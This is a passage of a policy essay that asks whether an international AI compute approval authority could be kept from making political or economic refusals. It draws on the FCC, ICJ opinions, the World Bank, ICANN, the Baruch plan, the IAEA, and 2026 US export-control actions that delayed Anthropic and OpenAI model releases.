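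Frankfurter added that Congress had not authorized the FCC to choose applicants by their political, economic or social views. The decision therefore allowed a broad standard but ruled out some of its most worrying uses, leaving later officials to argue about where the line was. Much of this wasn't strictly mission creep, because Congress had set the broad standard at the beginning. An AI treaty that required reviewers to approve "beneficial" workloads would also give them a broad standard from the start.

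In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase attacked the argument from scarcity in his article *The Federal Communications Commission*. He pointed out that nearly everything is scarce, yet we don't usually ask officials to decide who deserves land or steel. The government could define rights to frequencies and let people buy them. The same reasoning applies to a cap on AI chips. Once a workload had passed its safety review, an auction could decide who got the hardware, and nobody would have to compare a cancer model with a regional language model. But the publisher would probably lose the auction. Governments that disliked that result would want to subsidize worthy projects, and then officials would be judging worth again, although they would be awarding money rather than permission.

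### Fairness as a weapon

In 1949 the FCC adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 1969, again citing the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. Political campaigners used this neutral-sounding rule against their opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975) how Democrats in the 1960s organized demands for airtime against right-wing radio stations, hoping that answering them would become so expensive that stations would drop the programmes. The tactic could work without the FCC taking sides, because the complaint procedure itself cost stations money.

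The public-interest standard could also correct an injustice. WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, was notorious for its hostility to civil rights and for shutting Black people out of its programmes, though they were a large part of the city's audience. The FCC renewed its licence anyway. After a challenge by the United Church of Christ and local residents, an appeals court ordered the FCC in 1969 to take the licence away. People who want a charter that stops reviewers from considering content should admit that it would have protected WLBT.

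The FCC abandoned the Fairness Doctrine in 1987 after concluding that the growing number of outlets had weakened the case for it and that stations were avoiding controversial subjects for fear of complaints. President Reagan vetoed a bill to write the doctrine into law. Repeal left in place the public-interest standard on which the doctrine was based. It also left the equal-time rule, a separate statutory provision that requires a station giving airtime to one candidate to offer the same to competing candidates. Later officials therefore still had legal grounds to challenge programme content.

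### Pressure without a refusal

In January 2025 the outgoing FCC chair dismissed complaints against stations belonging to ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox. Brendan Carr, whom President Trump had chosen as the new chair, revived all but the Fox complaint. That complaint concerned false claims about the 2020 election and the owner's fitness to hold a licence, while the others concerned particular programmes and alleged favours to Kamala Harris's campaign. Because the complaints differed, reviving only three of them does not clearly fail the test of equal treatment.

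Mergers gave the FCC another opportunity to influence broadcasters, because it must approve the transfer of their licences to a new owner. In July 2025 it approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised a diversity of viewpoints, an ombudsman to hear complaints about bias at CBS, and an end to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. None of these promises concerned radio interference. Earlier that month Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's private lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview, though the settlement was not a formal condition of the approval.

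In September 2025 Carr threatened action over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel, saying the FCC could do this "the easy way or the hard way". The FCC had not refused or revoked anything, but within hours the station owner Nexstar announced it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar, which needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover, said it had made the decision by itself. That may be true, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

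The dispute became more formal in April 2026, when the FCC began an early review of eight ABC station licences that weren't close to expiring. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) reports that the agency cited the company's diversity practices, but acted during a fight over a Kimmel joke that had offended Trump. ABC says the FCC is retaliating because it dislikes the political content of the network's programmes. Carr answers that broadcasters get free use of public airwaves worth billions of dollars and must operate in the public interest in return. The early statute supports him in that this bargain has always been part of broadcast law, but that doesn't show that the bargain covers jokes about the president.

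ABC has also asked a federal judge to block the review. CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* reports that ABC's lawyer argued the company had to sit with its "head on a guillotine" while it waited for a decision. If so, the review affects ABC's behaviour while it lasts, whatever the FCC eventually decides. An AI developer renting chips while it waits for a decision on its application would be in a similar position, and a deadline would help it more than a longer list of grounds the reviewer may not use.

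News programmes are exempt from having to give candidates equal time, and in 2002 the FCC classified ABC's talk show *The View* as a news programme. Carr now wants to revisit that classification. Jacobson (2026) reports in *Carr's FCC ABCs* that, when asked about ABC's campaign to keep the exemption, Carr said the agency would follow the facts and the law. Officials can't decide whether a talk show counts as genuine news without looking at its content. Exemptions for "safe" or "medical" AI would have the same weakness, because whoever grants an exemption can threaten to withdraw it.

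### Differences from an AI authority

An ethics board is a small committee of local colleagues. If it refuses a study about a lying child, the refusal affects one university, and the researchers may be able to work elsewhere. An international approval authority would probably be more consistent than hundreds of separate boards, but its mistakes would apply everywhere, and a publisher it refused could not apply to another authority. Its inspectors might also answer to governments, which few professors on an ethics board do.

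Broadcast licensing differs from the approval of AI workloads because the licensed activity is speech. The FCC can hardly assess a station's service to the public without considering its programmes, whereas an AI authority could judge many workloads from computation, code and tests. However, American broadcasters can invoke the First Amendment in independent courts, while the publisher would have no equivalent recourse under the MIRI draft, where only governments can bring disputes.

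The stakes also differ. A bad radio licence won't kill millions of people, so Americans could wait decades for courts and legislators to correct the FCC. Governments would reasonably give an AI authority more freedom to refuse and less time to decide. The same urgency would make a political refusal harder to challenge, since the official could always reply that the critics were risking everyone's lives.

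## Have charter limits held in international organizations?

American broadcasters can take the FCC to court, but people who deal with an international organization usually can't sue it, so they depend on the wording of its charter and on whoever interprets it. Charter limits have sometimes worked. In 2024 ICANN, the corporation that coordinates internet domain names, declined a new role in policing content because its lawyers advised that its bylaws didn't allow it. The World Bank's charter has banned political considerations since 1944, yet the Bank now makes decisions that the ban once seemed to rule out.

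### Powers that a charter doesn't mention

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation for its own losses and on behalf of the victims of such attacks, but its Charter didn't mention a right to do so. The General Assembly asked the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, for advice. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the judges answered that the UN could bring both kinds of claim. They reasoned that an organization has the powers conferred on it "by necessary implication" as essential to its duties, which lawyers call implied powers. The UN needed to be able to protect its mediators itself, because a mediator who had to rely on his own government for protection might not be independent of it.

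An approval authority would have implied powers too. If it may approve a training run, it can presumably check that the chips are running the approved job. But its officials might also argue that they can't prevent superintelligence without reviewing runs too small to need approval. Green Hackworth, an American judge who dissented from part of the 1949 opinion, would have rejected that argument, because he thought the UN's implied powers were limited to those it needed to exercise the powers its Charter expressly granted. The majority inferred powers from the UN's purposes and functions, which gives officials a broader basis for claiming new ones.

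The International Court of Justice applied a stricter limit in 1996, when it declined, by 11 votes to 3, to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO had asked whether a country that used nuclear weapons would break international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. The Court based its decision, *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), on the principle of speciality, which holds that an organization has only the powers its member states gave it for particular purposes, whereas a state has a general power to act. The WHO could study the injuries that nuclear weapons cause and prepare to treat them. But the injuries would be the same whether or not the attack was legal, so the WHO didn't need to know about legality to do its job.

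The judges added that the idea of a specialized agency would mean very little if the WHO could rule on the legality of a weapon merely by showing that the weapon affected health. By the Court's reasoning, a subject doesn't fall within an organization's powers just because it might affect the organization's goals. This reasoning is useful against reviewers who rely on long chains of events to justify their authority over a workload.

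The WHO's assembly had approved the question by the required majority, but the judges held that a valid vote can't authorize an act beyond the organization's powers. A majority of governments therefore couldn't add job losses to an AI authority's criteria simply by passing a resolution. The Court also quoted a 1920s opinion that the commission managing the Danube could exercise its functions in full as long as its statute "does not impose restrictions upon it". It is therefore much safer for drafters to restrict a power expressly than to leave it unmentioned. The MIRI draft does this by exempting runs below 10²² FLOP from approval, but it has no equivalent rule about political content.

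Officials can still widen a charter through repeated practice. The judges accepted that an organization's own practice is evidence of what its charter means. They found that the WHO had no established practice of ruling on the legality of weapons, and a single contested resolution didn't create one. If an AI authority had refused inflammatory archives for ten years and no government had complained, its lawyers would have a better argument that its charter allowed the refusals.

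The ruling also had limited practical effect. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and the judges could consider the WHO's powers only because the WHO had asked them for an opinion. On the same day, they gave the General Assembly an opinion on almost the same subject.

### How the World Bank redefined "economic"

The World Bank lends to governments for development. Article IV of the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the charter of its main lending arm, forbids the Bank and its officers to "interfere in the political affairs of any member" or to be influenced by a member's political character. It also says that "only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions." The article thus excludes political grounds explicitly and limits decisions to a single permitted ground. The drafter of a charter for an AI authority could plausibly copy this wording and replace "economic" with "catastrophic".

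The American officials who helped design the Bank didn't expect these words to be enough. In a 1944 paper, the US Treasury conceded that "no set of rules will of itself completely eliminate political considerations". It also relied on technical experts to examine each loan, an Advisory Council of outsiders to guide general policy, and private investors, whose loans the Bank would mostly guarantee and who would care about getting their money back. According to a November 1990 memorandum by Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel (in the World Bank's *PRDDR* archive folder on governance), guarantees had never become the Bank's main business, and the Advisory Council hadn't met since 1950.

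The clause's first big test came in 1966, when the UN General Assembly passed resolutions against Bank lending to South Africa, because of apartheid, and to Portugal, because of its African colonies. The Bank refused to comply, citing the ban on political activity. The UN's lawyer replied that the ban covered only a country's internal politics and didn't protect a government violating its basic duties under the UN Charter. The Bank's view prevailed, so the rule against political judgement protected governments that didn't deserve it, much as a similar rule would have protected the television station WLBT.

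The Bank changed because of its own experience as a lender. Its charter required it to finance specific projects except in "special circumstances". From 1980 the Bank used this exception to lend to governments in financial trouble on condition that they changed their policies, and over the decade these loans made up about 18% of its main arm's lending. Staff found that the new policies failed when a country's administration didn't work, so they began to require governments to cut the number of civil servants, reorganize ministries and sell state companies. A 1989 staff study of Africa recommended the rule of law, a free press and respect for human rights. Some staff wanted the Bank to take on "governance" directly, while others warned that its credibility depended on staying out of politics.

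Shihata tried to settle this by asking which parts of governance were economic. He accepted four: civil service reform, legal reform, proper accounting for public money, and budget discipline. He argued that investors need to know the rules in advance and need courts that enforce them, so the Bank could help governments provide both. He ruled out favouring a party, preferring one form of government to another, or carrying political messages for rich donors. The Bank could consider political events only if its staff proved that they had "direct and obvious" economic effects, and minor effects weren't enough. He said anyone who wanted the Bank to promote democracy should amend the charter.

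Shihata's answer was careful, and his distinction is mostly sound, since a corrupt court can ruin an irrigation project. But he had replaced a test based on subject with one based on economic consequences, and later lawyers and presidents of the Bank could find such consequences in many more places. In June 1995 several of the Bank's directors complained that its documents increasingly contained political judgements on borrowers, and they asked for another legal opinion, which appeared as *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003). In 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, publicly attacked the "cancer of corruption", a subject that staff had treated as too political to name. In 2006 a later general counsel, Roberto Dañino, concluded that the Bank could consider human rights where they affected its economic work.

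More recent disputes concern whole countries. In March 2022 the Bank stopped its programmes in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine, although no Security Council decision required it. In August 2023 it stopped approving new public loans to Uganda, which had passed a law imposing severe penalties for homosexuality, including death in some cases. President Yoweri Museveni accused the Bank of using money to coerce his country. The Bank said the law contradicted its values, which isn't an economic reason. It also argued that development can't succeed if it excludes people, which could be an economic reason, since a gay man who fears arrest may avoid a clinic the Bank paid for. The Bank resumed lending to Uganda in 2025 after working out measures to protect people within its projects. Those measures fit the charter better than halting all new public loans did, because they dealt with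 a problem in the projects themselves.

Nobody outside the Bank can enforce the clause, and the Bank's rules make it easy for the charter's meaning to change while its text stays the same. The executive directors, who represent member governments, interpret their own charter, and the only appeal is to a board on which the same governments sit. Directors normally decide by a majority of votes, but an amendment needs the consent of 60% of the members, holding 85% of the votes. A group with just over half the votes can therefore accept a wider meaning of "economic", but a group with just over 15% can block any amendment, including one that would restore the narrower meaning.

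The World Bank memorandum also records successive general counsels' advice that the board had no legal remedy against a director who voted for political reasons but didn't admit it. Better wording couldn't close this gap. Some governments are open about their political reasons. A US law, for example, requires the American director to oppose most loans to governments that grossly violate human rights.

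Governments that wanted to attach political conditions to lending could do so honestly by founding a separate bank. In May 1990, 40 countries and two European institutions signed the charter of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which openly limits its help to countries committed to principles such as multiparty democracy.

### ICANN turns down a power over content

A company that wants to run a new internet domain ending, such as .shop, needs a contract with ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California. This makes ICANN a chokepoint that governments and copyright owners have often wanted to use. According to ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws*, ICANN added new limits to its bylaws in October 2016, when the US government gave up its special oversight role.

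ICANN's *Article 1 Mission, Commitments and Core Values* defines the mission as keeping the internet's system of names and numbers stable and secure. ICANN "shall not act outside its Mission", and it may not regulate either services that use these names and numbers or "the content that such services carry or provide". A separate article lets people and companies who have suffered harm ask a panel of outside arbitrators to rule that ICANN has exceeded these limits.

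The ban has exceptions. Nobody may use it to challenge the terms of contracts already in force in October 2016, or of later contracts that closely follow the old form. ICANN may also make agreements that include "public interest commitments" if the agreements serve its mission.

This last exception led to a dispute when ICANN prepared to accept applications for more domain endings. Some applicants might want to promise, for example, that a children's domain would carry no violent material, and ICANN would then have to enforce the promise. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* reports that groups representing businesses and intellectual property owners thought the bylaws already allowed this. They distinguished between ICANN imposing a rule and a company volunteering to follow one. A committee representing ordinary users also wanted such promises, but thought ICANN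 would have to amend its bylaws first.

In *Consultation Topic 2*, ICANN's board asked for advice because someone might challenge its power to negotiate and enforce content promises as outside its mission. The governments' advisory committee declined, at least for the time being, to support an amendment, and the trade news site Domain Incite thought this made one very unlikely. In June 2024 the board decided that the new contracts would exclude promises that restrict content, in a resolution quoted in *ICANN Board's June 2024 decisions touching on SubPro*. Becky Burr, a director, explained that the board had taken legal advice and concluded that the bylaws didn't let it enforce contractual promises to regulate content (Murphy 2024, *ICANN*, also for Domain Incite).

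ICANN's board asked its lawyers first because it could foresee a case, so nobody had to win one. Its decision also covers something a simple ban on political refusals would miss. If the publisher offers to remove the eyewitness accounts in return for a quick approval, an inspector can say that the offer was voluntary. The board refused to enforce even voluntary promises about content, and an AI charter could forbid inspectors to accept them.

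But a clause about content doesn't prevent political review on other grounds. In April 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the organization that runs .org to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, after California's attorney general urged it to. The board cited the deal's $360 million of debt and the change from a public-interest owner to a commercial one. Ethos replied that ICANN had overstepped its role. ICANN had a contractual right to review changes of control, and the debt could have threatened a service that millions of websites depend on. Still, the board was judging a sponsor and its business model, which the content ban didn't cover.

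### The atomic authority that the Soviet Union refused

The closest historical precedent for an AI approval authority is the Atomic Development Authority, an international body that was proposed in 1946 but never created. It was part of a plan for the international control of atomic energy, published that March by a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state. A board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its members, did most of the work on it. The plan divided atomic activities into dangerous and safe ones. Only the Authority would be allowed to carry out the dangerous ones, which were mining uranium, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and making bombs. Countries and companies could carry out safe activities, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, under much lighter supervision.

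The consultants had considered leaving dangerous plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but thought this would fail. The same plant could serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. If only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, the existence of a national one would be a warning, whatever its owners claimed. This arrangement reduces the need to judge purpose, but it gives the authority control over a whole branch of industry.

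The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946. It added punishments for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The authority would own or manage the dangerous activities and license the others. Baruch admitted that the line between the two kinds of activity was "not hard and fast" and wanted the authority to be able to revise it.

The consultants had counted some power reactors as safe because they thought producers could "denature" the fuel by mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. Within weeks of publication, government scientists warned that this protection was limited. By 1947, the plan that most members of the UN's atomic energy commission supported gave the international agency much more control over reactors. The change had a good technical reason and wasn't mission creep, but it meant that a safety body would control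 what people then expected to be a major source of electricity.

The Soviet Union objected to this. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, argued in 1946 that the plan violated national sovereignty, and he made the economic argument to the Security Council in March 1947. He said that an agency that owned and managed atomic plants would interfere in the internal life of countries. The agency's majority might make one-sided decisions, and the Soviet Union couldn't count on that majority's goodwill, so it wouldn't hand over the fate of its economy. He argued that officials who decided where reactors went would also decide which regions could industrialize, even if they were thinking only about bombs and had no plan to abuse the agency.

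Part of the American reply was in Baruch's proposal, which promised "as little interference as may be" with countries' economic plans once effective control was in place. American negotiators also repeated the consultants' argument that inspection alone couldn't stop a government from diverting material to weapons, so safety required some loss of sovereignty. The majority on the UN commission proposed writing production quotas into the treaty so the agency couldn't decide for itself how much atomic fuel each country could have.

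The quotas were the best part of this answer, because governments would negotiate a number in advance instead of relying on a promise of restraint. Baruch's promise was much weaker, since it let the authority judge how much interference was necessary. But the quotas only moved the economic choice from officials to the governments negotiating the treaty. That would be an improvement for anyone worried about mission creep, but it wouldn't help a country that expected to be outvoted.

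In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members endorsed the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Negotiations continued without success, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The economic objection may have been partly a pretext. Soviet scientists were already working on the bomb, and the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its weapons before controls began and refused to lose its veto. The plan's failure therefore doesn't establish that fear of economic control would defeat an AI treaty. The MIRI draft avoids Gromyko's complaint about hostile majorities by giving the United States and China a veto each, but India, France or Brazil could raise the same objection to two governments controlling the world's supply of AI chips.

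### Two lists in the IAEA Statute

Ten years after Baruch's speech, governments agreed on a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful atomic energy and checks that countries don't use its help for weapons. Its 1956 Statute contains two very different sets of approval criteria.

Article XI of the IAEA Statute applies when a country asks for help with a project. The Board of Governors must consider whether the project is useful, whether the country has enough money and trained people, and whether it could get the materials elsewhere. It must also consider safety standards, the fair distribution of resources, the needs of poorer regions and "such other matters as may be relevant". Governors can hardly avoid judging economic desirability under these criteria, and the last one allows almost anything else. Such broad discretion is reasonable for a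 body handing out scarce help, but it would be a bad model for one that decides whether people may use their own chips.

Under Article XII of its statute, the IAEA examines the design of nuclear plants in projects that it supports or has agreed to safeguard. It may approve a design "only from the view-point of assuring" that the plant won't serve a military purpose, meets health and safety standards and allows effective inspection. An official who thinks a reactor is a waste of money has no grounds to refuse its design. Governments have thus been willing to sign up to enumerated criteria for a technology that could destroy cities.

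That list has not been tested much, because countries mostly bought reactors from one another and the IAEA became chiefly an inspector, especially after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Governments have put more pressure on Article III, which forbids the IAEA to attach to its help "political, economic, military, or other conditions incompatible with the provisions of this Statute". The ban is weaker than it first appears, because it allows political conditions that are compatible with the rest of the Statute.

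In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection, the IAEA's General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. The suspension looks more like punishment than an attempt to protect inspections, because the assistance had no obvious connection with the raid, though supporters could argue that the attack had damaged the inspection system.

The IAEA was more careful with Iran. In December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for continuing to enrich uranium and restricted the help that the IAEA could give it. Dawn's *IAEA suspends N-aid projects in Iran* (2007) reports that Western governments wanted to cut many of the IAEA's projects there, while a group of developing countries resisted. The IAEA's staff compared each project with the Security Council's resolution. According to the IAEA (2007), they wanted to ensure that none of the help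 contributed to the sensitive nuclear activities named in the resolution.

In March 2007 the Board acted on the results. UN News' *In nuclear dispute with Iran UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid* (2007) reports 22 suspended projects, but DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007) is more precise: of 55 projects, the Board suspended 10, allowed 12 to go ahead only in part and after case-by-case checks, and let 33 continue. The Board decided by consensus, and Gulf News' *22 projects to be suspended* reports that even governments normally friendly to Iran agreed because the recommendation rested on the Security Council's authority.

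The Security Council is a political body, so politics certainly influenced this outcome. But IAEA officials had a published standard tied to weapons, so they didn't have to decide whether they approved of Iran's government. Most projects passed. The cuts may still have hurt safety, because Global Policy Forum describes one suspended project as helping Iran to provide "safe and reliable nuclear power generation".

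Article XVII sends disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice unless the parties settle them another way. Neither Israel nor Iran obtained a ruling on its suspension, so enforcing the Statute depended on the governments on the Board and in the General Conference. In 1981 most of those governments voted against Israel, and in 2007 they protected most of Iran's projects.

### Why ICANN's limit held better than the Bank's

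The World Bank's clause is easier to stretch than ICANN's. ICANN's lawyers could tell that a promise to keep violent material off a website concerned content. The Bank's lawyers had to decide whether a court system was economic, and almost everything a government does has some economic effect. The word "catastrophic" probably falls between the two, because some events are clearly catastrophic but people can argue about small probabilities and long chains of events.

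ICANN's board also expected outsiders to challenge it, whereas the Bank's directors interpret their own powers. The IAEA falls between the two, since disputes can formally go to an international court but seldom do. People also need a reason to object. Domain companies and campaigners followed ICANN's proposals closely and had lawyers. A poor country negotiating a loan may dislike a condition but is unlikely to argue with its lender about whether the charter allows it. An AI developer waiting for permission would probably behave more like the borrower, so it would help if others could bring a case on its behalf.

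Charter limits also seem to hold better when governments can pursue their political aims elsewhere. Governments that wanted to support democracy in Eastern Europe founded a new bank, and those that wanted to punish Iran went to the Security Council. Having an alternative doesn't always work, as the World Bank's recent decisions on Russia and Uganda show, but it gives officials a good answer when a government asks them to stretch their mandate.

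This evidence is weak. ICANN's content ban was less than eight years old when the board applied it in 2024. The World Bank opened in 1946 and didn't begin its policy loans until 1980, so its clause would also have seemed to be holding well after eight years. ICANN also isn't an organization of governments. Policing content would have drawn it into serious disputes, so it might have refused the job even under a vaguer charter.

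Three cases are also far too few to separate one cause from another. Suppose that exactly one of the three clauses was bound to weaken, and that chance alone determined which. Any feature found in only one of the three organizations would then have a one in three chance of matching the failure. If we compared five unrelated features like this, we would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that seemed to explain it. The cases can suggest what to put in a charter, but the argument that outside review or precise wording would work has to rest mostly on the incentives those measures create.

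## Have governments' reviews of AI already gone beyond safety?

China's review goes beyond safety by design. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must test them for content that violates "core socialist values". The American case is less clear. In June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the US government began to decide when two companies could release their most advanced models. There is strong evidence that this was informal licensing, but much weaker evidence that politics determined the decisions. A federal judge did find, however, that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against one of the companies.

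Both governments review finished models, whereas an approval authority would have to consent before training. Their reviews are also purely national, so they can't show how inspectors from rival governments would behave.

### A voluntary programme and a shutdown

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the government's intervention to that announcement.

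On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to outside partners, and would choose some of those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities", so the review had one technical subject but a secret threshold.

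Anthropic released two models a week later. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of cybersecurity partners could use it. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

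Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

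On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organizations. The same day OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Stack relays a figure of 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company was limiting access at the government's request and didn't want this to become "the long-term default". Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. OpenAI got the government's approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

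Officials then began to influence who could use the models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that both companies' lists of cybersecurity partners now needed government approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A few details leaked, including an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download, described in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The document was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

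By then the government had added a second arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six companies signed with the White House in late September. It is based on outside audits and internal controls, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that by the end of the year each must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when a committee of independent directors should also meet to review compliance.

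In early December, there was a secret framework for testing models and a public set of pledges, both formally voluntary. None of the new deadlines concerns models' output on politics or requires the government's consent to a release. But the pledges don't limit the Commerce Department's powers, which were used to take Fable offline.

### Why the disclaimer didn't prevent approvals

Section 3(c) of the June order provides that nothing "in this section" shall be construed to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits only what Section 3 authorizes, so it does not guarantee that no official will hold up a release, although a company could easily read it that way.

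The words "in this section" limit the disclaimer to section 3, which sets up the voluntary framework, so it doesn't cover what the government does under other laws. Section 3(c) means only that the framework doesn't create a power to require licences. It doesn't forbid licensing requirements, as it would if it read "no agency may require approval before release", so an official who has that power from another source can still use it. The word "mandatory" leaves another gap, because an official can ask a company to delay a launch without formally requiring it.

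Section 5(a) rules out a more generous reading because it preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", and Lutnick relied on such authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic couldn't have won a lawsuit by relying on the order alone, even if Lutnick's letter had plainly contradicted section 3(c). Both provisions are standard in executive orders, so their presence doesn't suggest that anyone was planning the June letter.

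Trump could have ordered the Commerce Secretary not to use export controls in this way, but he or any later president could have revoked that order. Trump had rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he returned to office.

An AI treaty could have the same weakness. Suppose its charter includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes the review of political content. A member government might still use its own export laws to deny chips to the publisher in the border province, and the authority's inspectors would have done nothing wrong. Because the disclaimer limits only the charter, the treaty would also have to commit member governments not to use their other powers for political review.

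### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

No court has ruled on whether Lutnick's letter was legal. It was an "is informed" letter, which allows the government to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

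Anthropic, however, hadn't sent the model anywhere. A foreign user types a question and receives an answer without possessing the weights. Export law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department had said in three opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't clearly have that power already.

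The government's best reply would probably be that users could extract some of the technology without seeing the weights through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. Programmers can also sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States expressly exclude that version.

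Neither ground fits the scope of Lutnick's letter very well. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere, including Canadians using the models for routine office work. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the risk finding had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The shutdown had lasted 18 days, which is a very long time for a company whose main product is offline but little time for a court to rule. An AI authority that delayed projects by a few weeks at a time could also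 go for years without a judge ruling on its methods.

### Was this licensing?

Critics with different politics describe the result in similar terms. The Center for American Progress calls it "de facto licensing", arguing that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation, calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really established involuntary pre-approval, and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approved. Their agreement shows that people with different views of Trump or of regulation can reach the same conclusion, but it isn't independent confirmation, because they all rely on the same few events.

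In a post announcing Fable's return, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In his letter to the company, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In July, a questioner in Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, what would happen if the next company didn't volunteer. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

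After that, an official who wanted to delay a launch would hardly need to issue an order. OpenAI complied with a request two weeks after Anthropic's models became unavailable. We can't know whether it would have refused if those models had stayed available. It wanted a good relationship with the government anyway, and it described the limited launch as the best route to a wider one.

The main argument against calling this licensing is that the rules never required consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, accurately describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". It even raises the opposite concern, that important developers might decline to take part and leave gaps. But by the time the briefing appeared on 9 July, the government had already withdrawn one model, approved its return and cleared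 another for launch. These events are better evidence of how the system worked than the order's text is.

A stronger objection is that evidence from two companies over one summer doesn't establish a general system. Cheaper open models were reportedly going to be exempt. The September pledges suggest that companies would hire their own auditors and wouldn't need an official's approval. So the evidence supports a claim of informal licensing only for the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Whether this became a standing requirement depends partly on a framework that the public can't read.

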